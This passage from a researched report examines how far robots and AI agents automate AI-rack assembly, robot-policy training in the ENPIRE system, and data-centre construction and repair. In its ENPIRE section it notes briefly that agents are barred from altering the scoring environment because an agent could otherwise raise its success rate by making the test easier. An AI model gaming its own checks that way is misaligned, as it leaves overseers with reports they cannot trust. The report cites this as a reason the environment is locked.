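The times may also leave out some of the work on the tray's parts. The CPU's memory, for example, now comes in modules that plug into eight sockets on each Strata board, so a person or machine has to insert up to 16 of them per tray. If that happens when the board is made, none of the tray times would include it. They almost certainly exclude the time needed to build the midplane and the tray's other modules. The claims therefore show that final assembly has become much faster, but not how much work the whole tray requires.

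### What the "100 percent automated" line covers

The claim that Foxconn builds Vera Rubin racks on a fully automated line goes back to an NVIDIA announcement of 26 August 2026. 聯合新聞網 reported that Foxconn's subsidiary Ingrasys assembled the first production rack on a "100 percent automated production line" and shipped it to Microsoft. The article's headline makes the same claim about the rack, but the details it goes on to give are narrower. NVIDIA said that robot arms assemble each compute tray in a 100 percent automated process.

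The explicit claim therefore covers the 18 compute trays. The report mentions the rack's nine switch trays but not who or what assembles them. It does not cover rack integration (fitting all the trays into the cabinet and connecting power and cooling), testing or rework. By October, a second 聯合新聞網 report had repeated the sentence about the rack without the detail about the trays, which makes the claim sound broader than the August account supports.

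Rack integration is a substantial job. In NVIDIA's laboratory, Tom's Hardware saw a mass of pipes and power cables behind the racks. Each rack also still has a cable unit at the back that links its trays. NVIDIA's next rack design, Kyber, extends the cable-free approach to these links. NVIDIA says Kyber's switches connect through a midplane, and expects the design to hold 576 GPUs by 2027.

No outsider appears to have checked the claim about the tray line. Journalists who visited the laboratory saw NVIDIA demonstrate how the parts slide together, which is good evidence that the tray is easy to assemble. They did not see robots assembling it in a factory. Besides Ingrasys, NVIDIA names more than 20 other companies making Vera Rubin systems, including Dell, Quanta and Wistron, but does not say how many use robots.

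### What the redesign saves at Foxconn's volume

Liu's figure of 2,000 racks a week would require 36,000 compute trays. At two hours a tray, assembling them would take 72,000 hours, or 1,800 full-time jobs at 40 hours a week. At 20 minutes a tray, it would take 12,000 hours, or 300 jobs, and at five minutes, 3,000 hours, or 75 jobs.

This is only an illustration, because not all of those racks are Vera Rubin NVL72s. 聯合新聞網 reported that Foxconn expected to ship the new rack in volume only from the fourth quarter of 2026, and that demand for the older GB series was expected to last at least into 2027.

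If people can assemble the new tray in 20 minutes, the redesign alone removes 60,000 of the 72,000 hours, and robots could take over at most the other 12,000. The redesign makes assembly easier to automate but reduces the labour that automation can save. Foxconn may still want robots for other reasons, such as consistent quality, night shifts or a shortage of workers in the United States.

Rework also matters more as assembly gets faster. At Bell's 95 percent, 1,800 of the 36,000 trays would be wrong the first time. If a technician needed an hour to find and fix each fault, rework would take 1,800 hours a week, compared with 3,000 hours to assemble all the trays at five minutes each. At 99 percent, rework would take 360 hours.

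### The work that moves upstream

The tray still needs the connections that cables used to make. Many are now copper tracks inside circuit boards, so the difficult work moves from the assembly bench to the factories that make boards, connectors and metal parts.

Rigid parts need tighter tolerances because they cannot bend to absorb small errors. If a connector's position depends on four parts, each accurate to within 0.1 millimetres, the errors can add up to 0.4 millimetres. A cable has enough slack to absorb that, but two rigid connectors may not meet. The manufacturer then has to make all four parts more accurate or give one of the connectors room to move. A Strata board is especially hard to align because it has to line up with the midplane at one end and the rack's cable unit at the other.

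Liu said that Vera Rubin requires machining accurate to less than one micron, a thousandth of a millimetre. This probably refers to the machining of small components or the moulds that produce them, since sliding a board into a tray would hardly need such accuracy. Foxconn also uses the phrase "sub-micron-level component manufacturing". The company sells precision manufacturing and so has an interest in stressing the difficulty, but its claim that the work demands high precision is plausible.

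The boards are also harder to make. Fast signals usually fade more quickly in a circuit board than in a good cable, so a board that replaces cables needs better materials and a careful layout. Faults can also take more work to fix. A technician can replace one bad cable, but has to unplug the nine modules attached to a midplane to replace it if a connector is damaged. NVIDIA says the new tray is faster to service, which is probably true for most repairs but perhaps not for replacing a midplane.

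This shift increases the machines' share of production, though counting the robots on the assembly line would not show it. Machines already etch circuit boards and place components on them, so when a connection moves from a cable into a board, existing machines take over work that people did by hand. The drawback is a greater dependence on specialised suppliers. In terms of closure, the new tray would be easier for a factory copying its own hardware to assemble, but its parts would be harder to make.

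Standardisation should help robots too. NVIDIA plans to publish the tray design as an open standard, and Chu and colleagues expect large cloud companies to have much less freedom to customise it than before. But they expect most of those companies to replace the BlueField-4 module with their own networking module or a simpler card, so a robot line will still have to handle several versions of the tray.

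### Jobs that people keep

- Performing steps. By NVIDIA's account, people perform none of the steps in compute-tray assembly on the Ingrasys line. The claim does not extend to rack integration, where people probably still do much of the work.
- Watching. NVIDIA has not said whether staff supervise the robot arms, or who runs the tests on finished trays and racks.
- Recovering from failures. Someone has to find and correct the faults in trays that are wrong the first time, which is one in 20 at Bell's starting rate and one or two in 100 at the rate he expects later.
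- Maintaining machines. The arms, grippers and fixtures need regular care, and alignment matters more than it did with cables because a robot that drifts out of position can damage an expensive connector.
- Engineering and direction. People redesigned the tray, and this did more to make automation possible than any reported improvement in the robots. They will have to adapt the line for customers' own modules and again for Kyber, which turns the compute units on their sides.

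## AI agents that train robots to install graphics cards

The Foxconn trials and the Vera Rubin redesign both depended on engineers, who must repeat much of their work for every new product. A research system called ENPIRE tests whether software can do part of that work. In ENPIRE, AI coding agents (programs built on language models that write, run and correct code) develop the control software for robot arms by experimenting on real arms. One task is to push a graphics card into its slot on a motherboard.

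*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which comes from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley. Its developers want robots to learn without the people who usually collect data, put the parts back after each attempt and adjust the algorithm. Conventional programming also needs people, because a programmer must supply new code and measurements for each new object (*Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, 2026).

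### How the loop works

ENPIRE stands for four modules: environment, policy improvement, rollout and evolution. A policy is the program or neural network that chooses the robot's movements, and a rollout is one run of the policy.

People and a coding agent build the environment module before training starts. The module keeps the arms within safe limits, scores each attempt and resets the scene. To create the scoring program, people record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specify how accurate and fast the scoring must be. The agent then writes code that distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones. For pins, this code combines the camera's view of the alignment, the height of the gripper and the contact force. For zip ties, two cameras must both show the strap passing through the head.

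Resetting the graphics card is itself a long task. The agent's program finds the motherboard and slot in the camera images, grips the card, uses the motor's torque to check its grip, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position.

Once the environment is finished, the agents can use it but not change it. Otherwise, an agent could raise its success rate by making the test easier. The rest of the loop runs without people:

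1. In the policy improvement module, the agent reads research papers, forms a hypothesis and edits the training code. The robot may imitate recorded demonstrations or learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), or the agent may write the control rules directly.
2. In the rollout module, a real robot runs the new policy while the environment module scores each attempt and resets the scene.
3. The agent studies the videos, movements and scores, and decides what to change next.
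4. In the evolution module, several agents test different ideas, each on its own robot. They share code through Git, a version-control system, and adopt changes that worked on another robot.

One team's run on the pin task produced more than 80 numbered ideas, most of which brought no gain. The most useful change to the algorithm kept the policy close to the demonstrations during trial-and-error learning and raised the team's average best success rate by 10.8 percentage points. An animation on the *ENPIRE* project page shows a gain of 12.5 points labelled "re-evaluate". If the label means the agents tested the same policy again, chance variation in the scores produced a larger gain than any single idea.

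When scores are noisy, any system that keeps the highest-scoring policy will sometimes keep one that was merely lucky. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, found this problem in a similar system that trains policies in simulation. In the one training run he measured, every rule that selected a policy by its score picked one that scored 5.6 to 10 points lower on new tests than the last version.

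### Results by task

Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. They used fleets of one, four and eight stations, each with two arms, a set of cameras, a workstation and its own agent.

| Task | Reported success | Time to reach the target | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into a marked position (Push-T) | 99%, but two of the three agents failed | About 5 hours with one robot, 2 hours with eight | Not given |
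| Insert pins into 4 mm holes | 99% | More than 1.5 hours with one robot, about 40 minutes with eight | Target of 50 successes in a row |
| Cut a zip tie | 99% | Not given | Not given |
| Insert a graphics card | "A high success rate" in the paper, 99% on the project page | Not given | Not given |

Of the four tasks, installing the graphics card has the weakest evidence. The paper's abstract lists the other three as examples of the 99 percent result but omits this one. The agents started with a written summary of what they had learned from the pin task. This suggests that experience can carry over between tasks, but Xiao and colleagues do not report how the agents would have done without the summary.

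Push-T shows how much harder real hardware is than simulation. All three agents solved it in simulation, where Codex and Claude Code reached 95 percent in about two hours. Two of the agents failed on real robots, where friction and the block's movement vary between attempts.

Larger fleets finish tasks sooner, a return that the newsletter Import AI (2026) called "compelling", but they use more robot time in total. Eight robots finished Push-T 2.5 times as fast as one, but used 16 robot-hours instead of five. For the pins, robot time rose from roughly 1.5 hours to 5.3. In larger fleets, agents spend more time reading each other's work while the robots wait. Their use of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, also grows faster than the fleet. Xiao and colleagues measure cost in tokens and give no total in money.

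### What 99 percent means

The project page gives the headline result as "99% pass@8". In tests of code-writing models, pass@k usually means the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds. If p is the chance of success on each try, then:

pass@8 = 1 − (1 − p)^8

A robot that succeeds on about 44 percent of its attempts can score 99 percent on pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a pass@8 of 0.99 requires (1 − p)^8 = 0.01, which gives p ≈ 0.44.

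However, Xiao and colleagues define success as completing the task within one rollout that allows eight retries. The robot makes each try after seeing the last one fail, so the tries are not independent and the 44 percent figure is only an illustration. A robot could score 99 percent by succeeding nine times in ten on the first try and fixing most of its failures later, or by always missing at first and then correcting itself.

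The paper argues that recovery matters as much as precision, which is partly right for a factory. A robot that notices a card has jammed and tries again saves a technician a trip, but retries take time and can damage parts. If each try independently had a 44 percent chance of success, the robot would need an average of 2.3 tries per card, and 18 percent of cards would need more than three. At 20 seconds per try, the average card would take 45 seconds, but the slowest would take eight tries, or 160 seconds. One card in 100 would still need a person, so about one in 13 eight-card servers would need help.

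A factory would need to know the success rate on the first try, the average and longest times including retries, and the share of cards or slots that the robot damages. It would also need far more trials, because fifty successes in a row show with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is above about 94 percent, and NVIDIA wants 99.5 percent for its busbar station. Even the 94 percent figure is too high if the agents tested many policies and stopped at the first to reach 50, since testing more policies makes a lucky streak more likely.

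### What people supplied

Jim Fan, who co-leads the NVIDIA laboratory behind ENPIRE, described the human contribution as very small. According to IT之家, he said the researchers only gave Codex an interface to the physical world, and that robots could improve overnight and staff could read the reports in the morning.

According to the paper, people chose the tasks, built eight identical stations and selected the cameras for each task. They set the safety limits, recorded the example attempts, specified the scoring requirements and gave feedback while the agents wrote the scoring and reset programs. They also supplied a training codebase and existing software for recognising objects and planning movements. The gripper limits its force so that the arm stalls on a bad contact instead of breaking something. The acknowledgements list five people who operated the robot fleet.

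Xiao and colleagues say the human effort is needed only once and benefits every later experiment and robot. This is reasonable for a station that will insert the same card a million times, but less convincing for NVIDIA's tester trays, which are redesigned so often that people would have to keep helping to build new environments. The training times in the table also exclude the time spent building the environment, which the paper does not report.

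Unmeasured human time is a wider problem in this research. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), in which agents write reusable tools for robots, acknowledges that nobody measured the time its author spent steering the agents, and that this time may offset some of the reported savings.

### Follow-up work and replication

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the ENPIRE experiments. The paper links to a code repository, but in August no models or datasets listed on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share them, cited the paper. This is weak evidence, since a laboratory could repeat the work without posting anything there.

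Reviewers have also been cautious about the term "self-improvement". In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) credit ENPIRE with letting agents revise the training process within fixed tasks, safety rules and reset conditions. Their strictest standard requires a revised process to learn better than the old one from the same starting point and with the same resources. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) cite a survey that found no robot project with independently verified recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself.

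Later projects try to reduce what people have to provide. *RAPID* (2026) lists three things that coding agents for robots usually need in advance: a testable definition of the task, a set of basic movements and an environment for testing. Its agent builds all three from one human demonstration. *RESET* (2026) also starts from one demonstration, but its agent practises in a simulated copy of the scene. The finished programs ran on four kinds of real robot with no further editing or human help, although one, a humanoid, attempted only half of the eight tasks. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) limits how often the scene may be reset and lets the agent decide when to ask for a demonstration. The limit excludes demonstrations, so it covers only part of the human effort.

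*Embodied First Exam* (2026), a newer benchmark in which coding agents control simulated robots, supports ENPIRE's emphasis on resets. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 28 percent of the default tests when it had only the robot's sensors and could not reset the scene. Its success rate rose to 53 percent with unlimited resets to saved states, and to 77 percent with full access to the simulator. A real robot cannot return to a saved state, so someone has to design a physical reset, which is the part of ENPIRE that still needs people.

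Agents are also beginning to design hardware. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), agents designed robots to cross obstacles. They passed 39 of 40 tasks at the easiest level and 19 of 40 at the hardest. Designing a machine is therefore probably harder to automate than tuning software for an existing one.

### From the bench to the factory

ENPIRE provides good evidence that agents can do the tuning part of a process engineer's job. Given a working test station and a clear definition of success, the best agents can choose a learning method, correct the code and reach a demanding target within hours. Xiao and colleagues also claim that their agents mastered the pin task faster than a leading human-in-the-loop method. This ability could shorten the slow tuning that follows each product change, and a production loop without human labour would need it. The evidence is much weaker that agents can do the work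 before tuning, such as deciding which steps to automate and designing the station.

The bench also makes the assembly task easier. For tasks that involve contact, ENPIRE resets the robot to the start of the hardest phase, such as the moment before the card enters the slot. The policy therefore gets more practice at that phase, but less at unpacking a card or bringing it to the board. Li and colleagues, like Han and colleagues, warn that restoring only convenient states removes the failures that a robot most needs to learn from. On a production line, a card may arrive at an odd angle or get stuck halfway.

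The scoring is also limited because a card can sit correctly in its slot and still not work, so a factory also needs an electrical test. Physical outcomes can also be hard to judge from camera images. According to Li and colleagues, the best of 13 vision-based programs for judging robot attempts reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77 on one benchmark, where guessing would give 0.5. ENPIRE's scoring programs should be more accurate because each handles a single task, and the one for pins also measures force. But any mistakes they make will affect the reported success rate.

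Experiments that last a few hours reveal little about wear. Han and colleagues point out that worn hardware or drifting calibration can make a previously good grasp fail, even if the software hasn't changed. A factory would need to detect this, stop the station and recheck the policy.

Installing graphics cards is less relevant to the newest AI racks, because a Vera Rubin tray has no separate graphics cards. The skill is more useful for conventional servers, and perhaps for installing network cards.

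### Jobs that people keep

- Performing steps. Robots inserted the cards and pulled them out again on the bench. The experiments did not include the rest of server assembly.
- Watching. The environment module scores every attempt, and Fan expects staff to read reports in the morning. The five fleet operators suggest that the robots still needed some attention.
- Recovering from failures. Retries and automatic resets deal with the expected failures. A person still has to step in when a card falls out of reach or a slot breaks.
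- Maintaining machines. People look after the arms, grippers and cameras, and Xiao and colleagues do not report how much work this takes.
- Engineering and direction. Agents choose the algorithms, write the training code and tune it. People choose the task, build the station, set the safety limits and define success, and they have to do much of this again when the product changes.

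## Robots in data-centre construction, installation and repair

Construction, installation and repair suit robots less well than factory assembly does, because a robot in a data centre has to travel to each job and may find different equipment every time.

Building a data centre also takes far more human work than running one. The Australian Computer Society article *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* reports 7,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent jobs at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. If the construction jobs last three years on average, the permanent staff would need more than 22 years to do as much work, and the first servers would be obsolete long before then.

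### Site and power construction

Investors have recently put large sums into self-driving earthmoving machines. These machines typically map the ground with sensors, compare the map with a digital model of the finished site and dig until the two match. Success is easy to define because anyone can measure how far the ground is from the planned height. Layout marking, in which a robot draws the positions of walls and pipes on a bare floor, and installing solar panels in long rows are attractive for similar reasons, as both repeat one simple action according to a digital plan.

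SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, is behind several of these ventures. In August 2026 it led a $200 million investment in Gravis Robotics, a Swiss university spin-out whose software drives excavators of several makes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Gravis Robotics has raised a $200M Series A led by SoftBank*). A month later it invested $225 million in ASI, a Utah company, and formed a joint venture to build autonomous construction equipment (Dina, 2026, *SoftBank invests $225M in ASI and forms autonomous construction venture*). The joint venture is for roads, airports and railways. Similar machines could level the ground for a server hall, but neither deal is evidence that robots are building data centres.

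SoftBank reportedly has a more direct plan, which is to set up a company called Roze AI that would use autonomous robots to build data centres faster, mainly in the United States. According to ServerNews' *SoftBank готовится отправить роботов строить дата-центры*, Roze would combine some of SoftBank's energy, land and infrastructure holdings, and SoftBank hoped to list it on the stock market in the second half of 2026 at a valuation of 100 billion dollars. The account relies on unnamed sources, SoftBank had not commented on it, and some SoftBank staff doubted that the listing would succeed. Few details are available about what the robots would do.

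Even with driverless excavators, building a data centre would require many skilled tradespeople. After the earthworks, crews have to connect transformers, pull heavy cables and join coolant pipes, often in cramped spaces that change from day to day. Meta doesn't seem to expect machines to take over this work soon. It says it needs more skilled workers and has started programmes to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026).

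### Moving racks and connecting cables

Moving racks is one of the more mature uses of robots inside data centres. In 2023, Meta showed motorised carts that carry racks weighing up to 1,500 kilograms with the equipment still inside, partly to protect staff from injury (TechRadar, *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks*). Meta now uses rack-moving robots at several sites, according to WIRED's sources, cited by TechRepublic. A Vera Rubin rack weighs about 1,800 kilograms, which is more than the 2023 carts could carry.

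Robots are much less advanced at cabling. Meta has been testing two dual-arm robots from Watney Robotics for cabling at its campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. In August 2026 they were still slower than technicians and worked under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots are not equipped for the intensive cabling that GB300 systems require. Foxconn's fixed arms had trouble with connectors too, and the Altoona robots must also find the right rack and reach past existing cables.

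The published accounts don't give the Watney robots' success rate or the number of cables they have connected. The widely repeated figure of 80 percent is one Meta worker's guess about a cable-swapping system that does not yet exist. The worker told WIRED that such a system, if successful, could eventually remove up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles. TechRadar dropped the limit to some roles in the headline of *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, which describes robots that "could replace up to 80% of human workload".

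### DSX POD: moving the building work into a factory

Another way to automate installation is to do less of it on site. On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA announced DSX POD, the container design that Foxconn also showed that month. Infobae's *Nvidia reduce de seis meses a 14 días el tiempo de instalación* (2026) reports that each container holds seven Vera Rubin racks with 504 GPUs, weighs about 28 tonnes and can travel by truck on ordinary roads. At 1.8 tonnes each, the racks make up less than half of that weight. The rest is the container and the equipment around the racks. That equipment includes network cabling, which TechRadar's *Nvidia reveals its mega DSX POD modular 'AI factory'* puts at roughly 17 kilometres.

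NVIDIA divides the work as follows:

1. At the factory, a manufacturer installs the racks, the network, the power equipment for each rack and the liquid cooling. It connects the racks to one another and tests the whole container.
2. Meanwhile, other crews prepare the site.
3. A truck delivers the container, and workers put it in place and connect it to the neighbouring containers and the site's supplies.
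4. Operators run a final burn-in test, which puts the hardware under heavy load so that weak parts fail before customers depend on them.

NVIDIA says this cuts deployment at a prepared site from six months to "as little as 14 days", a 13-fold improvement at best. It plans to deliver the first systems with 17 partners in early 2027, so nobody has yet measured a commercial installation. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* reported a more cautious estimate from Jensen Huang, who expected the time between equipment arriving and useful work starting to fall from "four to five months, down to about a month", a four- or fivefold improvement.

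Preparing the site is much of what makes a data centre slow to build. A "prepared site" must already have power, cooling and network connections, so someone must first secure the land and permits, build foundations and roads, obtain a grid connection or install generators, and set up the outdoor coolers that release the heat. On the estimate of 190 to 230 kilowatts per rack, one container needs 1.3 to 1.6 megawatts before cooling. A gigawatt site would hold between 620 and 750 containers, all dependent on the same electricity supply, and using containers does not shorten the wait for a grid connection.

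If preparing the site takes 18 months and installation takes another six, DSX POD cuts the total from 24 months to about 18 and a half, or by 23 percent. The percentage reduction is larger where a company already has power and an empty plot. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia launches new AI data center system to cut setup time* reports that NVIDIA intends the containers to work alongside ordinary data centres, and that customers could use them while the permanent buildings are under construction.

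Companies would pay for even a modest saving in time because idle hardware is expensive. Analysts put the price of one Vera Rubin rack at more than seven million dollars, so a container would hold racks worth about 50 million. Huang estimated that a gigawatt data centre can earn 40 billion dollars a year. At that rate, a three-month delay postpones 10 billion dollars of revenue. Huang sells the hardware and has reason to choose a high figure, but companies would still have a strong motive to build quickly if the true figure were half as large.

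NVIDIA says that its DSX POD design reduces specialised labour at the site, but much of the labour moves to the factory. The design does not by itself replace people with robots, and NVIDIA's announcement does not mention robots in the factory. The move could still help automation later, because a factory that builds hundreds of identical containers can use fixed machines and jigs that would be impractical in a building under construction. NVIDIA says that Foxconn's Houston plant will be the first to make the containers, but Foxconn has not announced any role in this for its humanoid robots there.

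### Repairing an optical link, step by step

The clearest account of robotic repair is a Microsoft workshop paper, *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024). It describes prototype robots for the optical links that connect racks. Each end of a link has a transceiver, a small plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back. The fibre cable plugs into the transceiver, which plugs into a switch or server.

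Links often fail only some of the time. Dirt on the polished end of a fibre can cause a link to "flap", or alternate between working and losing data, depending on temperature, humidity and vibration. Technicians therefore cannot always tell what is wrong, so they start with the cheapest repair, which is reseating the transceiver. They pull it out, wait a few seconds and push it back in, which restarts it and may improve the electrical contact. If the fault returns within a set time, they clean the transceiver and the fibre. After that they replace the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch.

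Cleaning is the most intricate of the tasks that Microsoft tried to automate. A link that carries 800 gigabits per second uses eight fibres in one connector, and each fibre needs its own inspection. The robots work in this order:

1. A camera system guides an arm through the cables to the faulty port. The gripper slides between neighbouring cables and gently moves them apart.
2. The gripper takes hold of the transceiver's pull tab, without pressing on the fibre, and pulls out the transceiver with the cable still attached.
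3. The arm puts the transceiver into a cleaning unit, whose cameras identify the type of module and connector.
4. The unit detaches the cable, then photographs the ends of the fibres and the inside of the transceiver.
5. It cleans whatever fails inspection, using wet and dry methods, and inspects it again. If a part still fails, the robot calls a person.
6. The unit reconnects the cable immediately, to keep out new dirt, and the arm returns the transceiver to its port.

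The whole operation took a few minutes. Inspecting eight fibres took less than 30 seconds, which Hong and colleagues say is faster than a well-trained person. They do not report a success rate or the number of repairs, so the paper shows that robots can do the steps, but not how reliably.

A robot's speed at the rack matters less than how soon it can start. According to Hong and colleagues, a repair usually happens within days, or within hours if it is urgent. Most of that time must be waiting. For example, a technician might arrive after two days and need ten minutes. A robot in the same row that starts after five minutes and needs twenty would restore the link in 25 minutes, although it works at half the technician's speed. A supervised robot loses most of this advantage because it has to wait for its supervisor.

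Robots could also reduce the damage that repairs cause. When a technician pushes cables aside to reach a faulty one, the movement can interrupt working links. Hong and colleagues want the robot to notify the network's control software in advance which cables it will touch, so that the software can reroute traffic.

Their scale for measuring progress adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

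| Level | Who does the repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technician, by hand | Most repairs today |
| 1 | A technician operating an automated device | Microsoft's cleaning unit, used alone |
| 2 | A robot, under supervision or remote control | Meta's cabling robots |
| 3 | A robot, from start to finish, with limited supervision | The aim of Microsoft's combined prototypes |
| 4 | Robots, for every repair in the building | None; Hong and colleagues consider it many years away |

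Hong and colleagues believe that moving from level 2 to levels 3 and 4 will be easier than reaching level 2. Self-driving cars give reason to doubt this, since cars that needed an attentive driver existed long before any that could drive without one. The rare cases that a supervisor handles are the hardest to automate. Meta's tests are another reason for doubt, since its cabling robots still needed supervision after more than a year.

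### Robots in working data centres

The oldest successful robots in data centres handle magnetic tape. ACS mentions tape autoloaders, which have long swapped backup tapes without human help. The task is easy because engineers designed the cartridges, shelves and robot together, and the robot works inside its own cabinet, where no stray cables block its path.

Robotic patch panels apply the same idea to optical fibre. A patch panel is a board where many fibres end, and a technician changes the network's layout by moving plugs from one socket to another. Several companies sell cabinets in which a machine moves the plugs. Hong and colleagues distinguish this from repair because it changes which fibres are connected but does not clean or replace a faulty one. They also cite a Nokia Bell Labs demonstration in which a mobile robot switched fibres and checked the new path.

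Meta is testing robots in rooms designed for people. Besides the cabling robots in Iowa, a Kinova arm switches servers off and on, and ABB machines reseat components at the Prometheus data centre in Ohio. A robot that tracks inventory also looks for failed equipment, but its camera cannot distinguish a red indicator light from a green one. The robots need time to recharge and have trouble with cables on the floor. People have to open doors for them or guide them between buildings, according to tbreak.

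Some of these problems have cheap solutions, such as a colour camera or an automatic door. The variety of equipment is harder to solve. Hong and colleagues found tens of transceiver designs in large data centres. The electrical contacts are standard, but the end that a hand or gripper holds varies in shape, colour and stiffness. They recommend that manufacturers standardise that end. SoftBank has designed a rack without cables so that robots can install servers, replace faulty modules and inspect equipment. Identical DSX POD containers might also help if NVIDIA's many partners keep to one layout.

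Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field has seen "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution". That is a fair description of repair, but robots already routinely move racks and handle tapes.

Hyperscale Data, an American company with a 30-megawatt data centre in Michigan, has a much larger plan for humanoids. ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* (2026) reported in June that the company intended to buy 143 robots from the Chinese manufacturer Agibot for 13.4 million dollars, or about 94,000 dollars each, starting with 30 in the third quarter. These first robots are for a training laboratory on the site and are supposed to collect data, help train AI models and assist in running the facility. The announcement is mainly about the laboratory and sets no target for repairs.

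Hong and colleagues argue against using humanoid robots for this work. Technicians already struggle to get their fingers between densely packed cables, and a robot with human-like hands would have the same problem. Racks can also be so tall that people find it hard to remove heavy equipment from the top. They argue that small machines that share parts and do one task each would be cheaper and easier to maintain.

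Repairs outside the data centre depend just as much on people. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026) describes how software raises an alarm and helps staff locate a fault, and field technicians then repair the fibre or replace the module. According to the paper, AI agents should speed up the diagnosis. Technicians will still have to travel to the fault to repair it.

### How long a data centre could run without technicians

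If every technician left, a large data centre would not stop at once. It would lose capacity as parts failed, and the speed of the decline would depend on how often they fail and how much each failure takes down. If each unit fails f times a year on average and nobody repairs it, then after t years:

share still working = e^(−f × t)

The table below shows how long an NVL72 data centre would take to lose a tenth of its capacity if only its compute trays failed. The failure rates are assumed. In the middle column a failure stops only that tray, and in the last column it stops the whole rack of 18 trays.

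| Assumed failures per tray per year | Only the tray stops | The whole rack stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 months | 43 days |
| 10% | 13 months | 21 days |
| 20% | 6 months | 11 days |

The design of the system therefore affects the answer more than the failure rate does. Microsoft's Hyrax approach lets a server keep working after some of its parts fail. Microsoft Research's *News & features* says this reduces the need for immediate repairs. Tolerating failures is harder in AI clusters, where thousands of processors work on one problem. Hong and colleagues warn that a single failed link or memory module can take a large part of such a cluster offline, and that a spare for every link would be too expensive and use too much energy.

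Failures in optical links would shorten the times in the table, since Hong and colleagues say a significant share of hardware failures occur in the network. A cooling failure could end operations much more suddenly, because a liquid-cooled rack has to shut down when its coolant stops. Data centres guard against this with backup pumps, but these only work well if someone repairs the first pump before the second fails. If two pumps each fail an average of 0.1 times a year and either can do the job alone, the chance that both are out of order at once at some point in five years is about 0.03 percent with repairs within a day and about 15 percent without repairs. A large site has many such pairs, so without repairs some would probably lose both pumps in the first year.

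On these assumptions, a data centre could run for between a few days and about two years before losing a tenth of its capacity. A firm estimate would need measured failure rates for the specific processors, optics and pumps, and a record of which failures stop other equipment. A gigawatt site with 4,300 racks would have about 77,000 compute trays, and if 5 percent failed each year, about 11 would fail each day. A small crew could replace that many, but someone would have to be on site every day.

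Engineers planning data centres in orbit cannot send a technician to repair them. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) presents a planning model for a one-megawatt cluster that relies on robots for repairs. The model sets aside 9 to 16 tonnes for spare units, a reserve node and the equipment that makes repairs possible. The most important robots must be available about 99.95 percent of the time, which allows about four hours out of action a year, and they must be able to rescue one another. The paper lists such robots among the technologies that engineers have yet to develop. At gigawatt scale, the design still needs technical staff, warehouses, repair facilities and regular deliveries of replacement hardware.

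### Jobs that people keep

- Performing steps. People still do most of the electrical and mechanical work on a building site, connect nearly all the cables and carry out most repairs. Robots move racks and handle tapes. DSX POD would move many installation steps to a factory, but NVIDIA has not said that robots will perform them there.
- Watching. Software detects most hardware failures and creates the repair request. People supervise the cabling robots and check indicator lights that the inventory robot cannot read.
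- Recovering from failures. Microsoft's cleaning robot calls a person when a fibre fails inspection after cleaning. Technicians also have to deal with damaged sockets, leaks and robots that get stuck.
- Maintaining machines. The robots need care too, and Hong and colleagues warn that today's data-centre technicians could simply become robot technicians.
- Engineering and direction. People choose and prepare the site, secure its power supply and design the building. They also decide how much spare capacity to buy and when a repair is worth the risk of disturbing machines that still work.

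## Factories where robots build robots

Robots have worked in factories that make other robots for longer than they have worked in data centres. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine-tool controllers, has used its own robot arms to make more arms since at least 2001. In 2026 several makers of humanoids opened production lines with claimed capacities of 10,000 robots a year or more, and one of them, the Chinese company UBTech, describes its plant as one where robots build robots. That description is more accurate for some stages of production than others, because machines need far less human help to shape metal than to assemble a robot.

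### What FANUC's machines do

A robot arm starts as rough metal castings, which are machined to accurate dimensions and then assembled with motors, gears, cables and electronics. Machining suits unattended work because a fixture holds each part in a known position while the machine repeats the same cuts.

FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes the company's largest machining plant, which opened in 2018. Driverless carts link the stages:

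1. Robots pick rough parts out of a disordered pile with an electromagnet or a suction gripper, and change their fingers to suit the part.
2. The parts go to 13 cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. A camera finds the part, and a robot clamps it in the machine and later takes it out.
3. A large robot holds the part while a small one removes the sharp edges. People used to fasten each part to a fixture for this step.
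4. Automatic equipment feeds the parts to a measuring machine.
5. A conveyor takes them to the robot factory next door.

When a camera fails to find a part, the cell tries again instead of stopping. FANUC says these retries make long unattended runs possible. Suppose 60 machine tools each receive a new part every 20 minutes, which makes 4,320 loadings a day. If the camera fails once in 1,000 attempts and every failure needs a person, someone has to step in about four times a day. If the robot tries again and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, a person is needed only about once in eight months. The real gain is probably smaller, because the camera may well miss the same part again.

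Even here, inspection is incomplete. FANUC lists visual checks and the inspection of screws as tasks that it still finds difficult to automate.

For the rest of its production, FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* goes through the company's plants one by one:

| What the plant makes | What machines do | Human work mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Machined parts | Run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends | None |
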